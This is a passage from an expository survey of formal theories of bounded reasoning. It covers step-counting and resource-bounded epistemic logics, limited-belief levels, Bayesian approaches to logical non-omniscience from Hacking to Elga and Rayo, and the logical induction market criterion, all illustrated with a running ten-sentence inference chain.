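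The tests require only that an assertion of knowledge be long when every proof of the known statement is long. They do not limit what an agent can learn, since for every theorem A of the step-counting system, KₙA is also a theorem for some n. They also do not distinguish an agent that has done the reasoning from one that has not started. The program can learn p10 in nineteen steps whether or not it has taken the first. Artemov and Kuznets restrict the tests to theorems and leave knowledge that depends on further assumptions, such as p1, to future work.

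### Why easy steps add up

A tempting compromise is an agent that always sees the easy consequences of its beliefs but misses some of the hard ones. An argument that Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, credits to Jens Christian Bjerring and Mark Jago shows that no such agent exists, if a single application of a simple rule counts as easy. He states it for the impossible worlds that an agent may consider:

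1. Suppose that some premises are true in a world, but one of their consequences, C, is not.
2. Take any proof of C from the premises. Since C is not true in the world, the proof contains a first sentence that is not true there.
3. This sentence is not a premise, so it comes from earlier sentences by one application of a rule, and those earlier sentences are all true in the world.
4. The world therefore already breaks an easy inference.

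So a world that respects every easy inference respects every inference. The same argument applies to awareness sets and sets of beliefs. An agent that has the ten stored sentences but lacks p10 must have one of the letters p1 to p9 but not the next. The argument also applies to Kaplan and Schubert's belief machines, which must either miss some one-step inferences or complete whole chains at once.

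People do make mistakes with some simple rules, so one could object that a single step is not always easy. That objection does not apply to the chain example, where every step applies modus ponens to two very short sentences. The original argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. But we can tell that an agent has had time for three steps and not for nine without finding a sharp line between easy and hard inferences.

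Rasmussen concludes that a satisfactory theory must meet two requirements. First, the agent's knowledge must not be closed under any rule of inference, so the agent may know a rule's premises without knowing the conclusion. Second, an agent that knows the premises and the rule must be able to infer the conclusion, given sufficient resources. He argues that a theory describing only a single state of knowledge cannot meet both, because it either guarantees some conclusions, which violates the first requirement, or guarantees none, leaving the agent unable to reason. A theory that describes the reasoning between one state and the next can meet both.

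### Counting steps

Programs built from condition–action rules, which are common in artificial intelligence and business software, already work this way. Jago's *Rule-based and Resource-bounded* models them as a branching diagram of belief states. In each cycle, the program picks one rule whose conditions it believes and adds the rule's conclusion to its beliefs. If several rules apply, the diagram branches.

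In his example, one rule makes anyone who has spent more than 1,000 a premium customer, and another gives premium customers ten per cent off any product. The program believes that Jones has spent that much and that the shop sells an iBook and sunglasses. In the first cycle, the program can derive only that Jones is a premium customer. In the second, it may derive the discount on either product, and in the third it derives the discount on the other. It may therefore have derived the iBook discount after two cycles, but it is certain to have done so only after three.

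With the ten sentences of the chain example, the program has only one new inference available at each step, so it derives p10 after exactly nine cycles. Suppose it also stores q1 and five conditionals leading from q1 to q6. It can still derive p10 in nine cycles, but it may need up to fourteen, because it may spend five on the other chain. Jago proves that bad choices only delay a program of this kind. Two programs that start with the same beliefs and make different choices can always reach the same beliefs later, because agents in his models never forget or revise anything.

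Planning depends on both how long the program might take and how long it might need in the worst case. Even if the program finishes in nine cycles when all goes well, a designer cannot safely promise customers an answer within ten, because the worst case may take longer.

Rasmussen gives each rule its own operator and cost. If modus ponens costs μ units, ⟨MP⟩^μ A means that A is true after some application of modus ponens at that cost. In his logic, one can prove that an agent that knows the ten stored sentences knows p10 after nine applications, at a total cost of 9μ. It does not follow that the agent knows p2 before reasoning. If each application costs two units and the agent has ten, it can reach p6. A modeller can also decide which rules an agent has. This was impossible in Ho's first logics, where every agent can eventually reach every propositional tautology.

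As Rasmussen states it, however, the central axiom is too strong. Suppose the agent knows A and "A implies B". The axiom allows it to apply modus ponens and come to know B, while everything else that was true remains true. "Everything else" may include the sentence "the agent does not know B", in which case the agent would both know B and not know it after the step. This contradiction can be avoided only if the agent already knew B, which is the closure Rasmussen wanted to avoid. The axiom should carry over only sentences that reasoning cannot make false. Ho's earlier logics had a restriction of this kind.

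The mistake is hard to spot in a list of axioms, but a model of how each step changes what the agent knows would have made it visible. Bjerring and Mattias Skipper gave such models in 2018, using impossible worlds and a single operator ⟨n⟩ for n steps of reasoning. In the chain example, an agent limited to three steps can come to believe p4 and "p4 implies p5", but not p5. What an agent can reach in three steps is therefore not closed under modus ponens, which answers the collapse argument.

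Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, doubts that anyone could justify a particular limit n on the number of reasoning steps. If an agent can take three steps, it is hard to say why it could not take four. Such a limit also counts all steps equally, although people find some rules much harder to apply than others.

### Rules that use up time and memory

Solaki replaces the number of steps with a supply of resources. Every rule has a cost for each resource, such as time and memory, and the agent has a limited capacity for each. The agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, including impossible ones. When it applies a rule, the model changes in two ways:

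- An impossible world that contains the premises gives way to one that also contains the conclusion. If the conclusion directly contradicts something in the world, the agent stops considering that world.
- The agent's capacity falls by the cost of the rule.

The agent can apply a rule only if it has the rule and can still afford it.

In Solaki's example, Alice sees two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She knows that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The first card shows A and the second shows 7. She needs modus ponens to conclude that the first has an even number on the back, and modus tollens to conclude that the second has no vowel on the back. Modus tollens leads from "P implies Q" and "not Q" to "not P". She starts with five units of time and four of memory.

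| | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's capacity at the start | 5 | 4 |
| Cost of modus ponens | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of modus tollens | 3 | 2 |
| What remains after both | 1 | 0 |

At first, Alice considers an impossible world where the second card has a vowel and a 7. Applying modus tollens adds "no vowel" to what is true there. This contradicts the vowel, so she rules the world out. By the end she knows both conclusions. With one less unit of memory, she could have drawn only one of them.

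With the same capacity and costs, Alice would stop at p3 in the chain example, because two applications of modus ponens would use up her memory. She would still have three units of time left. To reach p10, she would need nine units of time and eighteen of memory.

This result shows a weakness in the treatment of memory. Used time cannot be recovered, but a person who has inferred p2 from p1 no longer needs to keep p1 in mind and can use the space for the next conditional. The Maryland program with room for eight sentences in its short-term memory worked this way and could follow a chain of any length. Solaki's agent never recovers the memory it uses, yet it still knows every premise it has used. Letting the agent recover memory when it drops a premise could fix this, but the model would then have to track what the agent still has in mind.

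### Charging only for case distinctions

Another group of logics treats short and long chains of inference as equally demanding. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, start from the observation that people find common-sense reasoning easy, and they look for a logic that separates obvious conclusions from difficult ones. They replace a single kind of explicit belief with a series of levels, numbered from 0. The level of a conclusion depends on how deeply the agent must nest case distinctions to reach it.

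Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) study a closely related logic in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*. At level 0, the agent believes what it has stored and whatever follows by unit propagation, which removes alternatives that known facts rule out. For example, "p or q" and "not p" give q. At level 1, the agent may also pick one unknown, consider each of its possible values, and accept a conclusion that it reaches at level 0 in every case. At level 2, it may split each of those cases again by picking another unknown, and so on.

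Suppose an agent has stored that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, that Frank is rich if he is her father, and that Fred is rich if he is her father. At level 0, the agent cannot conclude that Frank or Fred is rich, because it does not know which conditional to apply. At level 1, it considers the possible fathers one by one. If the father is Frank, then Frank is rich, and if he is Fred, then Fred is rich. Any other father contradicts what the agent has stored, so it concludes that Frank or Fred is rich.

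The chain example doesn't require the agent to distinguish between cases. "p1 implies p2" amounts to "not p1 or p2", and since p1 rules out the first alternative, p2 follows by unit propagation. The agent therefore believes p10 at level 0, as it would the last proposition in a million-link chain. This fails Rasmussen's first requirement, but it makes good sense as an account of what is easy for computers, because a program can do all the unit propagation it needs in polynomial time, and its running time rises steeply only when it has to consider combinations of cases.

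The known method for deciding whether an agent believes a query at level k takes time proportional to at most

2ᵏ · sᵏ⁺³,

where s is the combined size of the stored sentences and the query. For any fixed level this is a polynomial, though its degree rises with the level. If the level is high enough to distinguish cases for every unknown, the agent believes everything that follows classically. In the quantifier-free language that Chen and colleagues consider, deciding what follows classically is a problem in co-NP.

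One might expect the levels in between to be easier than unlimited reasoning. Chen and colleagues prove that if the level is part of the question, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder. An agent without a limit can simply go through all the cases. If it has only k distinctions to spend, someone has to find out whether any way of spending them will work, and the order can matter. Suppose the agent has stored four sentences:

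- f or g or h
- f or not g or h
- not f or j or h
- not f or not j or h

It can derive h with two distinctions by considering f first, then g if f is false or j if f is true. It cannot consider g before f, because the case where f is true would still depend on j, and it would have no distinction left.

In a variant of the chain example, a good choice of distinctions greatly reduces the number needed. A pair of alternatives replaces each letter, so the agent has "a1 or b1" and nine conditionals, from "if a1 or b1, then a2 or b2" to "if a9 or b9, then a10 or b10". An agent that works forwards distinguishes a1 from b1 to obtain "a2 or b2", then a2 from b2, and so on, and needs nine nested distinctions to reach "a10 or b10". An agent that starts at the other end needs only two, one on whether a10 is true and one on whether b10 is. If either is true, the conclusion holds at once. If both are false,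 unit propagation runs back through all nine conditionals and contradicts "a1 or b1". The agent therefore believes the conclusion at level 2, however long the chain is.

The agent in this logic thus always makes the best possible choice of cases, even though finding that choice may take more work than reasoning through the cases. To predict what a particular program will believe, we would also need to know how it chooses cases.

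### Limits on nested knowledge

A budget can also limit how far an agent follows other people's reasoning. In 2023, Farid Arthaud and Martin Rinard proposed a depth-bounded epistemic logic in which each agent can handle knowledge operators nested only to a certain depth. They apply it to the muddy children puzzle, in which a father tells a group of children that at least one of them has mud on their forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows their own state. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own.

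If Ann and Ben are the only muddy ones, neither can answer the first time. Ann then reasons that if she were clean, Ben would have seen no mud and known that he was muddy. Since he didn't answer, she concludes that she is muddy. This takes one level of reasoning about someone else's knowledge. If Cara is muddy too, Ann has to consider what Ben would have concluded about what Cara would have known, which takes two levels. Each further muddy child adds another level. A child who cannot reason through that many levels does not reach the answer this way, however long she thinks.

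The chain example contains no statements about anybody's knowledge, so a limit of this kind does not delay p10. Such a limit describes a different weakness from the program's lack of time, and an agent may have both.

### Where the costs come from

Most of these logics let the modeller decide how much of each resource an inference uses. Solaki says that realistic values must come from experiments and offers the numbers in the card example only as an illustration. The four units of memory reflect Nelson Cowan's work on the limits of working memory, and the longer time for modus tollens reflects the finding that people do worse with it than with modus ponens.

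Psychologists have found that people take longer to answer questions that require certain inference rules than questions that require others. Frank Rijmen and Paul De Boeck found in 2001 that predicting how hard a problem will be requires giving different rules different weights, and a 2015 study that Solaki cites calculated such weights from data. These weights measure difficulty, but they don't specify how many seconds a rule takes or how many items it requires someone to hold in memory.

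Researchers also disagree about what makes an inference hard. Some attribute the difficulty to the length of a mental proof and the rules it uses, others to the number of situations a person has to picture. Difficulty may even vary between applications of the same rule, since modus ponens is harder to apply to two long, complicated sentences than to "p1" and "p1 implies p2". Solaki therefore assigns an amount of effort to particular applications of a rule and does not choose between the theories.

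A program's designer can time each step, measure how much memory it takes, and test whether a small budget is enough for a given kind of task. Chen and colleagues report that low belief levels worked well in experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper, though they describe these as confined domains.

Knowing how much effort each inference takes does not determine how much effort a question deserves. Klassen and colleagues leave that decision to a separate mechanism in the agent, which would then call on the reasoning program. They mention a proposal by the logician Robert Kowalski for agents that repeatedly take in information, reason for a limited time and act. If the program in the chain example may take three steps in each round and keeps its conclusions, it will have derived p4 when the agent first has to act, p7 the second time and p10 the third.

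## Credences for agents that have not done the proofs, from 1967

A program that has to act after three steps of the chain example has derived p4 but not p10. If the right action depends on p10, the program needs an estimate of how likely p10 is. Bayesianism, the standard theory of such estimates, represents an agent's credences by a probability function and has the agent revise them as evidence comes in. It doesn't help the program, because on this theory an agent that is certain of the ten stored sentences is already certain of p10.

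### Why the axioms leave no room for doubt

Write cr(A) for an agent's credence in A. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a standard set of axioms for credences in sentences:

- cr(A) is never below 0;
- if A is a logical truth, cr(A) = 1;
- if logic rules out that A and B are both true, cr(A or B) = cr(A) + cr(B).

The second axiom gives every theorem of logic credence 1, since a sound system proves only logical truths. A few more steps show that if A entails B, then A can never be more probable than B.

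1. B and "not B" exclude each other, and "B or not B" is a logical truth, so cr(B) + cr(not B) = 1. The same holds for any other sentence, so no credence is above 1.
2. Since A entails B, A and "not B" also exclude each other. So cr(A or not B) = cr(A) + cr(not B), which equals cr(A) + 1 − cr(B).
3. This sum is itself a credence, so it is at most 1. Therefore cr(A) ≤ cr(B).

An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of all their consequences. The same rules constrain agents that are less than certain. If the program has credence 0.99 in each of its ten sentences, its credence that at least one of them is false can be at most 0.10. Its credence that all ten are true must then be at least 0.90, and so must its credence in p10, which follows from them, even if the program has never applied modus ponens.

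In 1967 the American statistician L. J. Savage, who had done much to establish the theory of personal probability, raised the example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967, republished online in 2012) starts from this example.

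Most people who had not computed the digit would give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 1/10. The Dutch book argument seems to show that this is irrational. The argument treats credences as betting prices, so someone with credence 1/10 in a sentence will buy or sell, for 10p, a bet that pays £1 if the sentence is true. Credences are coherent if no set of bets at these prices loses money in every possible world. If the digit is 3, it is 3 in every possible world, so a person who sells the bet on 3 for 10p loses 90p in all of them.

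In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber finds this absurd. He argues that not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Hacking and the bookmaker who hasn't computed the digit

To profit from the person's credence of 1/10, a bookmaker has to know the digit, because it determines which bet to buy. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking built his proposal on this point. According to Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (2020), he replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. Something is personally possible for an agent if she does not know it is false. Her credences are at fault only if they lose money in every case personally possible for her.

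Someone who gives each digit 1/10 passes this test, because all ten possibilities are open to her and her credences add up to 1. If she gave each digit 1/5, she would fail. A bookmaker who knows only that exactly one digit is right could sell her all ten bets for £2 and pay out £1. The probability laws still apply to her, but only where she knows the relevant logical facts. She must be certain of a logical truth if she knows that it is one, and if she knows that two sentences exclude each other, her credence in their disjunction must be the sum of her credences in each. Garrabrant (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, later replaced the bookmaker with traders who have limited computing power.

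Hacking put no closure conditions on personal possibility, because even closure under modus ponens would bring back something close to omniscience. In the chain example, an agent who has not noticed that p2 follows from her first two sentences may therefore be certain of both and give p2 a credence of 1/2. Hacking expected that a bookmaker on the agent's own level could still force her to reason. But the philosopher Ellery Eells replied in 1985, in a passage Skipper and Bjerring quote, that if the bookmaker has to be as unaware as the agent, she counts as rational whenever she hasn't noticed her own incoherence, however obvious it is.

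### Good's evolving probabilities

The British statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that probabilities can change through thought alone. A chess player's credence that a certain move wins may rise as she analyses the position, although the board has not changed. Good called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". As Garber reconstructs the idea, an agent who discovers that A entails B sets her credence in B given A to 1, then makes her other credences as coherent as she can. Coherence becomes a goal, and she may break any of the laws of probability until she discovers the logical fact that exposes the violation.

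Garber objects that Good's rule hardly constrains how an agent's credences change after a proof. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis h credence 0.4 and "h and e" credence 0.3, and then proves that h entails e. The two credences must now be equal. She could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. Good's rule allows all three, so her confidence in h could fall, stay the same or rise.

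The rule also keeps logical learning separate from ordinary learning. When a Bayesian agent learns a fact E, she normally conditionalises, so her new credence in any sentence A is her old credence in A given E. This always yields a definite answer. Garber wanted the discovery of an entailment to work in the same way, partly to solve a puzzle from the history of science.

### Garber on Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

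On the standard Bayesian account, which Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, also takes as his starting point, evidence E confirms a theory T for a person if and only if cr(T given E) is greater than cr(T). The American philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that evidence the person already knows can never meet this condition. If cr(E) = 1, then

cr(T given E) = cr(T and E) / cr(E) = cr(T).

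In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The old observation seems to have strengthened his confidence in the theory.

Garber traces the puzzle to logical omniscience. In 1915 Einstein learned that his theory accounted for the shift, which a logically omniscient physicist would have known as soon as he formulated the theory. Good's rule cannot represent the discovery either. If Einstein was already certain of the shift, his credence in the shift given the theory was 1, and the rule does not change it.

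Garber's solution compares Bayesianism to a hand-held calculator, rather than a scientific robot with a single language for everything. A scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand, which can include "h entails e", written h ⊢ e. This counts as an atomic sentence, so it is true in some of the problem's possible states and false in others. The scientist can therefore give it a credence between 0 and 1 without accepting bets that lose in every state. If she later proves the entailment, she conditionalises on it.

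To give the symbol some of the meaning of "entails", Garber adds one condition, which he calls K:

cr(B given "A and A ⊢ B") = 1.

He illustrates the result with a scientist who is certain of e and has these credences:

| | h ⊢ e | not (h ⊢ e) |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| not h | 0.1 | 0.5 |

She starts with credence 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in h. When she discovers that h entails e, only the left-hand column remains. Her credence in h rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the old evidence has supported the new theory through a proof.

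Garber shows that learning the entailment raises her credence in h only if she thought the entailment more likely if h is true than if h is false. He admits that he found no illuminating account of when this is reasonable. He would not expect this condition to hold if h were an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and e were Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Glymour told him that the history of Einstein's case seemed to fit. But Glymour also thought that the change in credence was the least interesting part, and that philosophers should ask which structural connections between theory and evidence produce it.

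Credences in the sentences in Garber's calculator must still obey all the usual probability laws, because violating them leads to a loss in every state. The main objection is that this still asks too much. Garber's agent must be certain of every logical truth in its local language, and Skipper and Bjerring again cite Eells, who pointed out in 1985 that even a small local language contains extremely complex logical truths, because its sentences can be combined repeatedly with "and", "or" and "not".

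In the chain example, the agent is therefore certain of p10 from the outset. Entering the conditionals as atomic sentences, such as "p1 ⊢ p2", does not prevent this. Condition K in effect closes certainty under modus ponens, so an agent certain of p1 and of "p1 ⊢ p2" is also certain of p2, then of p3, and so on to the end of the chain. The agent may still doubt the atomic sentence "p1 ⊢ p10", since K does not guarantee that entailments combine into longer ones.

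K also does little to make "⊢" mean entailment. Garber remarks in a note that K would also hold if "A ⊢ B" meant "A and B". The scientist's discovery is a logical one only because she reads "⊢" as entailment, and she finds the proof outside the calculator.

### Gaifman's limited set of sentences

In a 2004 article on reasoning with limited resources, the logician Haim Gaifman required an agent's credences to be coherent only over a finite set of sentences, and only with respect to logical relations that the agent can prove using only sentences in that set. The set contains the sentences that the agent is considering and has the resources to handle, so it depends on the agent's situation. If the set grows, new proofs become available and the credences may have to change.

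For example, let the set contain the axioms of arithmetic and the sentence "193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1", but not the lines of Cole's multiplication. The set does not contain the whole proof, so a credence between 0 and 1 is acceptable. Once someone adds the missing lines, the credence must be 1. This explains quite well why mathematicians could reasonably be unsure before 1903 but not afterwards.

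It works less well for the chain example. A set that includes the ten stored sentences and the letters p1 to p10 contains every line of the proof of p10, so the agent must be certain of p10 before taking any step. If p5 is missing from the set, the proof breaks off at p4 and the laws no longer settle the credence in p10. But the program lacks p10 at the start because it has not had time to derive it. It has been considering p5 from the start, since p5 appears in two of its conditionals. An account of how the agent's attention moves from one sentence to the next would fit the program better.

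### Watson and the note

Elga and Rayo took their notion of local coherence from Gaifman and added such an account. They want a theory of rational decisions, and begin with a case that the standard theory gets wrong. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a very hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. Obviously Watson may make the slight effort of looking at it. But the standard theory treats him as already certain of the answer, so the note is worth nothing to him and looking at it is a waste of effort.

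If a theory dropped the probability laws altogether, Watson could look, but he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. A theory also cannot keep the laws for obvious entailments alone, because a chain of obvious steps can lead to an entailment that is not obvious, for credences just as for beliefs.

Elga and Rayo therefore give Watson several probability functions instead of one, in the spirit of Stalnaker's fragments. A table pairs each kind of situation with the function he uses there, and he should choose the option with the highest expected value according to that function. They illustrate this with two people who both know how to spell "dreamt". When they need a six-letter word ending in "mt" for a crossword, one writes it down and the other is stuck. The second person can use the information to write an essay but not to solve the crossword.

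Each function obeys all the probability axioms as far as sets of possible worlds are concerned. Sentences are a different matter, because in some of these worlds people use "and", "or" or "not" in deviant ways. An agent who understands these words must rule out deviant uses only for the sentences at the front of her mind. If she is attending to A and B, her credences must satisfy these laws:

- cr(not A) = 1 − cr(A);
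- cr(A or B) = cr(A) + cr(B) − cr(A and B);
- cr(A and B) is no higher than cr(A) or cr(B).

The laws bind the agent because she understands the words and is thinking about the sentences, and this justification does not involve bets with a bookmaker. But the laws can be too strict. Elga and Rayo credit the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who knows that the next card has a 4/52 chance of being an ace, a 13/52 chance of being a heart and a 1/52 chance of being both. The laws require her to immediately assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", though we would often forgive her for getting the sum wrong.

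When an agent attends to new sentences, every function in her table conditionalises on the logical information this makes available. In the chain example, "p1 implies p2" amounts to "not p1 or p2". If the agent attends to p1, "not p1" and p2 together, she rules out the worlds where "not" and "or" behave oddly with these sentences and becomes certain of p2. Eight more acts of attention, one for each remaining conditional, make her certain of p10. A chain of a million links would take a million such acts if she took the links one at a time.

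This also gives Elga and Rayo an answer to Bjerring and Tang's argument against Stalnaker. That argument requires a single fragment containing all ten premises and the general rule of modus ponens. Watson's functions need not include the general rule, only the instances of it that he has attended to. But on this account, the general rule may be missing from every row of the table, even for someone who plainly knows it. Elga and Rayo reply that believing something is a matter of how the whole table disposes a person to act and speak, and does not require high credence in any one row.

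### Deciding whether to think

Thinking then becomes one of the things an agent can choose to do. One of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, because its first part amounts to S, its middle part to "not both S and W", and its last part to W. But Watson has not yet looked at the parts, and he thinks the sentence might well be true.

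Suppose a person is offered a bet that gains him £95 if a sentence is true and loses him £5 if it is false, and his credence in the sentence is 1/2. If he takes the bet at once, his expected profit is half of £95 minus half of £5, or £45. If he expects that he can settle the question by thinking first, he will bet only if the sentence turns out to be true, so his expected profit is half of £95, or £47.50. Thinking is therefore worthwhile if the effort costs him less than £2.50. The same calculation answers Savage's worry about the digit of π, since a person need not compute the digit if the computation costs more than the expected gain.

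Elga and Rayo apply this rule to each thought in turn. Watson attends to "S" and "¬W", then to "S & ¬W" and "S", and so on, as long as he expects to learn something from a new part of the sentence. In the end his credence in the sentence is 0, and he declines the bet.

Watson can choose well only if he has sensible credences about which thoughts will be useful, and Elga and Rayo assume that he does. Brody and Perlis's agent needed the same kind of foresight because it had to rank its possible inferences before drawing them. Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which threatens a regress. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this and accept that an agent must at some point just pick an option. They also assume that Watson never forgets what he has worked out.

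### Laws that an agent can come to satisfy

Skipper and Bjerring add probabilities to the step-counting models they developed in 2018, without using fragments. An agent's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds, possible and impossible, where the sentence is true. Since an impossible world can leave out any sentence, the agent may have credence 0 in even the simplest logical truth. Before she reasons, she generally need not be certain of theorems or follow the rule about consequences.

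The laws return as descriptions of what she can achieve. When she takes up to n steps of reasoning, each impossible world gives way to one that contains some further sentences inferable from it in n steps, and the new world inherits the old one's probability. Skipper and Bjerring prove three main results:

- if B can be derived from A in n steps and the agent's credence in A is x, she can raise her credence in B to at least x by some n-step process;
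- if A can be proved from no premises in n steps, she can become certain of A by some n-step process;
- if B can be derived from A in n steps, she can bring her credence in B given A to 1 by some n-step process.

These laws depend on the agent's ability to carry out the inferences. If the program has credence 0.99 in each of its ten sentences, the worlds that lack at least one of them have a total probability of at most 0.10. Every other world acquires p10 after nine steps, so the program can then have a credence of at least 0.90 in p10, the same bound that the standard axioms imposed at the start.

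Conditional credence needs a new definition, because a world may contain the sentences A and B without containing their conjunction. Skipper and Bjerring define the credence in A given B as the probability of the worlds that contain both sentences, divided by the probability of the worlds that contain B. Bayes' theorem, which relates the credence in A given B to the credence in B given A, still holds.

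Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the framework describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory should not try to do the latter, since an agent who drew every conclusion within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities. Elga and Rayo's treatment of Watson suggests that a theory can offer some guidance, because theirs recommends some thoughts over others without recommending all of them.

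A more serious problem is that no credence can fall in Skipper and Bjerring's models, even in a sentence the agent has refuted, because reasoning adds sentences to worlds and never removes a sentence or a world. Suppose an agent accepts the axioms of arithmetic and divides her credence equally among ten worlds, one for each possible value of the digit of π. She then computes that the digit is 3. Every world now contains "the digit is 3", so her credence in that sentence is 1. But one world also contains "the digit is 7", so her credence in 7 remains 1/10 and she would still pay 10p for a bet on it. Conditionalising on her result changes nothing, because all ten worlds contain it. One possible remedy comes from Solaki's models, in which agents stop considering a world when a conclusion directly contradicts something in it. If the agent did the same here and rescaled the remaining probabilities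 to add up to 1, her credence in 7 would fall to 0.

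## Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality, from 2016

Skipper and Bjerring describe how an agent's credences change when it reasons, but their theory hardly constrains the credences it starts with. Someone who has not computed a remote digit of π may give a credence of 1/10 or 9/10 to its being 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for credences in statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the credences as prices in a market for sentences. Roughly, they meet the standard if no fast program can make unlimited profits in the market while risking only a limited amount. Hacking had suggested that a fair bookmaker should know no more than the person betting, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookmaker's computing time.

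### A market for sentences

Time passes in numbered days, and the agent may compute for longer each day. A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of sentences, which the agent can read. Dₙ is the finite set of sentences published by day n. In the main example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

On each day the agent writes down a price between 0 and 1 for finitely many sentences, and every other sentence has price 0. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the agent's credence in φ that day. If the price is 0.75, anyone may buy a share in φ from the agent or sell one to it for 75 cents. Because the agent has to write its prices down, the model separates what the agent believes from what it could work out. For example, most people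 know that "1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count the ones before they can judge a similar sentence with sixteen of them.

A trader is a program that produces an order every day, stating how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The order can depend on all the prices up to that day, but it must meet two conditions:

- The trader must be efficiently computable, which means that the time it takes to produce the order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
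- The order must vary continuously with the prices. A trader may buy less and less as a price rises towards 50 cents, but it may not jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

Many shares never pay out, because some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings using worlds, which assign true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world can contain false arithmetic, such as a wrong factor of 2^67 − 1, until the deductive process publishes something that rules it out.

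A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares there. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is then short:

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process publishes the sentence, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. The most the trader could have lost is what it spent before publication. The agent's prices therefore fail the criterion.

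*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the definition uses worlds rather than actual payments. A market that paid only when someone proved a sentence would price the sentence's provability, not its truth. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even though neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved. The trader could exploit an agent that kept offering these prices.

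Suppose the deductive process in the chain example publishes the ten stored sentences on day 1. Then p10 is true in every plausible world from that day, so the accounting is omniscient about "implies", though the prices need not be. The agent may offer p10 at 40 cents on day 1 and for many days afterwards, but it can't do so forever, because a trader that bought a share a day would gain 60 cents on each one. For any level below $1, the price must eventually rise above that level and stay there, but the criterion sets no deadline.

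### Two traders and the digits of π

Suppose the agent has to price a new sentence every day, of the form "the digit of π at this position is a 7". The positions must lie so far out that no trader can compute the digit on the day the agent first prices it. Garrabrant and colleagues choose them with the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. If the agent priced the nth digit on day n, a trader could compute the answer, because doing so takes time polynomial in n.

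If the agent prices every new sentence at 30 cents, a trader can sell a share in one, wait until the deductive process settles it, and then sell a share in the next. Over a thousand sales the trader receives $300. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so it pays out about $100 and keeps about $200. It has only one unsettled bet at a time, on which it can lose at most 70 cents. If the agent charged 5 cents instead, a trader could buy a thousand shares for $50 and collect about $100.

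Adding a second trader shows how the price might move. The buyer is a program that acts as if 30 per cent of the digits were 7s, and the seller is a program that uses the correct figure of 10 per cent. The buyer orders shares in proportion to how far the price is below 30 cents, and the seller offers them in proportion to how far it is above 10 cents. Each also trades in proportion to the money it has. The market settles at the price where the two orders cancel out.

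| Buyer's money : seller's money | Price at which the orders cancel | Buyer's average loss per share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| 1 : 3 | 15 cents | 5 cents |
| 1 : 9 | 12 cents | 2 cents |
| 1 : 19 | 11 cents | 1 cent |

At each of these prices the buyer overpays, so money flows to the seller and the price drops towards 10 cents. The drop slows as the price gets closer to 10 cents, because the buyer overpays by less.

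### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm does with all traders what the example does with two:

1. It lists all efficiently computable traders and takes more of them into account each day.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget in a plausible world. A trader's winnings add to what it can bet.
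3. It adds the scaled orders together, with weights that shrink so fast along the list that the total possible loss is finite. The result acts as a single large trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's order for the day can gain almost nothing in any world, at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n.

Such prices exist because the large trader's orders vary continuously with price. If it would buy a sentence at a low price and sell it at a high one, then at some price in between it would do neither. For many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees such prices.

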